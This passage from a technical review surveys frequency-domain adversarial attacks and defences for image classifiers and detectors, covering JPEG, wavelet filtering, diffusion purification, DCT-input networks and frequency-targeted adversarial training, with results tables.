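| Square Attack | 0.50 | 26.67% | 15.33% |
| ECLIPSE | 0.15 | 89.33% | 18.67% |

By the strictest measure, two images from SimBA-DCT and three from the pixel version survived. The paper's own attack, ECLIPSE, also produces fairly smooth perturbations because it blurs its estimated gradients.

The most important difference between the two studies is when the compression happens. In Guo's test, every query passed through JPEG, so the attack kept only changes that still worked after compression. This made the attack adaptive in effect, although the attacker didn't need to know which defence was in place. SimBA-DCT had no such feedback. It also normally stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image just past the decision boundary, where losing even a little of the perturbation can reverse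 the result.

The size of the perturbation probably matters too. A squared error of 0.001 corresponds to an L2 norm of 12.27, four times the average of 3.06 in the original untargeted ImageNet tests of SimBA-DCT. Panebianco's targeted attacks may have needed larger changes than that. The low-frequency transfer attacks on the NeurIPS 2017 defences also had no feedback from their targets, but with a budget of 16/255 they still got past the image processing.

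So low frequencies alone don't guarantee that a perturbation survives. They also don't fully explain Guo's result, because 3-bit rounding acts on each pixel separately and doesn't target any frequency. In that test, the low-frequency attack probably benefited, as it does against undefended ImageNet networks, from guesses that more often point in a useful direction.

### Detecting an attack from its spectrum

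An attack that stays in a fixed frequency band can leave a visible edge in the spectrum. Images altered by SimBA-DCT have a square of extra energy in the low-frequency corner of the whole-image DCT. Panebianco and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each attack to tell original images from altered ones using features of their DCT spectra.

For SimBA-DCT, the detector raised no false alarms (precision 1.00) but missed more than half of the altered images (recall 0.47). Its area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the alarm threshold, was 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was 0.63 for the pixel version of SimBA, 0.50 for ECLIPSE and 0.96 for Square Attack, which starts from a pattern with strong high-frequency traces.

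The detector scored higher on SimBA-DCT than on pixel SimBA, but the gap is smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.12 on each score. These attacks were also not designed to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about the detector could fade the frequency band out gradually instead of cutting it off sharply.

### Filtering wavelet bands

The simplest wavelet defence deletes the detail bands, or shrinks their coefficients, and rebuilds the image. This leaves the low-frequency part of the attack in place. It also removes information the network needs, which is why Pramanick and colleagues rejected the approach.

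Even when Niu and colleagues filtered only the perturbation and left the photograph intact, removing all the detail bands wasn't enough to restore accuracy. Accuracy recovered only when they removed LL together with LH and HL.

Part of the reason is that most perturbations are stronger than they need to be. In another test, Niu and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of an FGSM perturbation with a budget of 8/255, and accuracy rose only from 11% to 17%. Under the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the remaining fifth should do about as much harm as a full perturbation with a budget of 1.6/255. This fits the accuracy measured under full FGSM perturbations, which was 16.4% at 1/255 and 11% at 2/255. A filter therefore has to remove nearly all of the harmful part before the network recovers.

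Niu and colleagues concluded that a defence should treat every band. Their defence applies a wavelet transform to features that a small network extracts from the image. It compresses the three detail bands into a sixth of their channels, shrinks LL, and then rebuilds the image. In the earlier comparison, it kept 53.7% accuracy at 8/255 and 70% on unaltered images. Leaving LL untreated lowered accuracy by up to 19.1 percentage points, and leaving the detail bands untreated lowered it by up to 23.5.

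Another test used an adaptive attack, which ran up to 100 steps of PGD through the whole defence. With perturbations limited to 4/255, accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 39.7% for an adversarially trained network. But each attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error. The defence also pushes many internal values towards −1 or 1, the flat ends of the tanh function, where gradients nearly vanish. PGD may have failed because it lacked useful gradients, as it does against JPEG's rounding, so the result is weak evidence of robustness.

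The 2025 denoiser from Pramanick and colleagues keeps the detail bands (LH, HL and HH) and uses a transformer to combine them with the image. At each of three scales, it adds the three bands together, enlarges the sum to the image's size at that scale, and uses it to help rebuild a clean image. They then retrain the classifier on the denoised images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 defended this way reached 83% to 84% accuracy under four attacks with a budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps. The undefended network scored 92.11% on unaltered images.

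| Attack | Denoiser alone | Denoiser and retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.71% | 84.06% |
| PGD | 74.81% | 83.29% |
| Momentum | 68.75% | 83.95% |
| Basic iterative method | 73.25% | 83.91% |

Retraining therefore accounts for 8 to 15 points. None of the four is an adaptive attack that computes its gradient through the denoiser. All the denoiser's operations have usable gradients, so an attacker with the model could run PGD through it without the straight-through estimator. Until someone runs that attack, these scores can't show that the denoiser is stronger than adversarial training, which scored 59% to 65% in the same comparison.

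### A wavelet filter for patches

Zhang and colleagues more thoroughly tested their own defence against patches and printed clothing. The defence blurs regions with unusually large Haar detail coefficients, then passes the picture to the person detector. It does this with zero, one, two and three wavelet levels and merges the detections, because the same printed pattern falls into different bands depending on how far away the person is.

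They designed three adaptive attacks, all of which optimise a patch with full knowledge of the defence:

- The direct attack follows the gradient through both the blurring and the detector.
- The loss attack also penalises large detail coefficients, so that the defence has less to notice.
- The range attack keeps all pixel values in the patch within 0.17 of one another, on a scale from 0 to 1, which keeps it below the detection threshold.

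The scores are AP50, a measure of detection quality in which a predicted box is correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half.

| Attack | Wavelet filter alone | Wavelet filter and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71.68% | 90.04% |
| Loss | 71.85% | 88.00% |
| Range | 58.78% | 92.71% |

Adversarial training alone scored 55.46% against this type of patch, so the filter and the training both contribute a lot. The combination scored 96.12% on unaltered pictures, about the same as the adversarially trained detector without the filter. Other attacks reduced its score further, to 62.04% for a patch on a T-shirt and 54.64% for clothing with a camouflage pattern.

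Zhang and colleagues explain the success by saying that the filter catches strong patterns and adversarial training handles the faint ones it misses. They support this with a bound showing that if no pixel changes by more than ε, no detail coefficient at level i changes by more than 2^i ε. But they then use the bound in reverse to argue that small detail coefficients imply small pixel changes, which doesn't follow. A large, evenly grey patch can differ greatly from the shirt beneath it even though its detail coefficients are zero everywhere except at its edges.

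The filter can therefore miss a strong pattern if it is smooth enough. The loss attack comes closest to exploiting this weakness, because it discourages detail without limiting the overall change. It lowered the full defence's score the most, but only to 88%.

### Burying the perturbation in noise

Diffusion purification adds Gaussian noise to the image, without choosing a frequency band, and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, hoping to remove the perturbation too. In *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) tested it on ImageNet against attacks that changed pixels, the strengths of an image's Fourier waves, the positions of those waves, or combinations of these. None of the attacks used DCT or wavelet coefficients. The table averages the results over five versions of the attack.

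| Network | Unaltered | Unaltered, purified | Attacked | Attacked, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.69% | 70.08% | 7.52% | 65.58% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.47% | 75.96% | 0.90% | 74.74% |
| Swin-B | 84.57% | 78.83% | 0.01% | 77.34% |

Purification recovered most of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 5 to 7 points. In a smaller test on ResNet-50, adding less noise preserved more accuracy on unaltered images but removed less of the attack.

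Purification showed no weakness at low frequencies. The perturbations against the two transformers lay mainly at middle to low frequencies, and purification brought accuracy to within 1.5 points of the purified originals. For ResNet-50, whose perturbations were mostly high-frequency, the gap was 4.5 points. The perturbations may also have differed in size, so this isn't a clean comparison of frequencies. In principle, low-frequency changes should survive purification best, because the added noise has equal energy at every frequency while a photograph's own energy is mostly low-frequency. With the usual noise schedule, however, the noise has a standard deviation of about 59 brightness steps, enough to swamp a faint perturbation in nearly any band.

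The attacks appear to target the classifiers without purification, so they aren't adaptive. This also affects the paper's comparison with adversarial training, in which an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 39.53% accuracy under attack and purification reached 66.21%. The perturbations used against the trained network were made for that network, but those used against the purifier apparently didn't account for purification. An adaptive attacker would have to backpropagate through many denoising steps and average over the random noise. This takes a lot of computation, but IDATA, the wavelet attack inside a diffusion model, already passes gradients through a similar series of steps.

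### Networks that take DCT coefficients as input

A network can also use block DCT coefficients as its input. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024) replaced the first layers of common networks with a fixed block DCT. For each 8 by 8 block, the next layer receives 192 numbers, 64 for each colour channel.

They attacked these networks with 100 steps of white-box PGD on the pixels. The gradient passes easily through the DCT, so the attack accounts for the transform. Each of the four DCT networks kept more accuracy than its ordinary counterpart on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, a DenseNet with DCT input scored 58.4% at a budget of 0.003, while the ordinary one scored 19.6%. But 0.003 is less than one brightness step. At 0.01, which is about 2.5 steps and under a third of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the scores were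 18.5% and 0.8%.

The new coordinates can't be the whole explanation, because a layer of learned 8 by 8 filters could reproduce the DCT exactly. Liao and colleagues built a network with such a layer as a control and replaced some of its learned filters with DCT filters, starting from the lowest frequency. They tested only a ResNet-18 on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

| First layer | Unaltered | Budget 0.003 | Budget 0.01 |
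|---|---|---|---|
| All filters learned | 79.6% | 47.2% | 5.8% |
| Lowest 3 of 192 from the DCT | 79.4% | 65.8% | 26.4% |
| Lowest quarter from the DCT | 78.6% | 66.0% | 30.8% |
| All from the DCT | 80.8% | 67.2% | 31.2% |

Most of the benefit comes from three filters that average each colour channel in a block. Using DCT filters for the highest quarter of frequencies instead gave only 54.4% and 10.1%. Block averages are large in most photographs, so a perturbation with a tiny pixel budget changes them very little in proportion. A network that relies on them more is therefore less vulnerable to such a perturbation.

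When Liao and colleagues applied PGD directly to the coefficients, accuracy fell to between 0% and 5.6% at the larger of two budgets. Coefficient and pixel budgets aren't comparable, so this doesn't show that the networks are especially vulnerable to changes in coefficients. Even the smaller coefficient budget, also 0.003, let some pixels change by 0.122, or 31 brightness steps, and the resulting patterns were visible.

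The sign steps also pushed many coefficients to the limit of the budget, so the histogram of coefficient values had two peaks instead of one at zero. A simple test detected all of the attacked images. Here too, the attacker hadn't tried to evade the detector and could have spread the changes more evenly.

### Training against chosen frequencies

Maiya and colleagues changed the training instead of the input. For each dataset, they trained 64 networks, each on perturbations limited to one block DCT frequency. They then attacked every trained network at every frequency with white-box PGD. There was no separate filter to get around, so these tests count as adaptive.

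Each network resisted attacks at the frequency it had trained on. Networks trained on middle or high frequencies also resisted attacks at a fairly broad range of other frequencies, while those trained on low frequencies resisted a narrower range. Yin and colleagues had reported in 2019 that training with low-frequency perturbations gave no protection at low frequencies, but they had used random noise. Training with low-frequency perturbations optimised to fool the network did give protection.

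Ordinary adversarial training is costly in clean accuracy. In the networks that Amerehi and Healy compared, it lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures from 75.78% to 63.86% for ResNet-50 and from 82.61% to 67.77% for ViT-B/16. Maiya and colleagues asked whether the choice of frequencies could reduce this cost. They divided the spectrum into a lower and an upper half and built each training step as

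λ · α · sign(g_low) + (1 − λ) · α · sign(g_high),

where g_low and g_high are the parts of the gradient in the two halves and α is the step size. They trained ten networks per dataset with different values of λ.

On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a larger λ made the networks more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. These networks need low frequencies for accuracy and are also vulnerable to changes in them, so training the networks to be less sensitive to those changes affects both robustness and accuracy. In a related test, a network whose training favoured high frequencies was more accurate on unaltered images than one whose training favoured low frequencies. The low-frequency network behaved much like one with ordinary adversarial training.

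Robustness on ImageNet dropped steeply when training favoured the low half of the frequencies too strongly, at λ = 0.9. Maiya and colleagues attribute this to neglect of the frequencies just above the midpoint. On CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks are most vulnerable at higher frequencies, robustness first rose and then fell sharply as λ increased. A value of λ that works for one dataset can therefore leave a network trained on another vulnerable.
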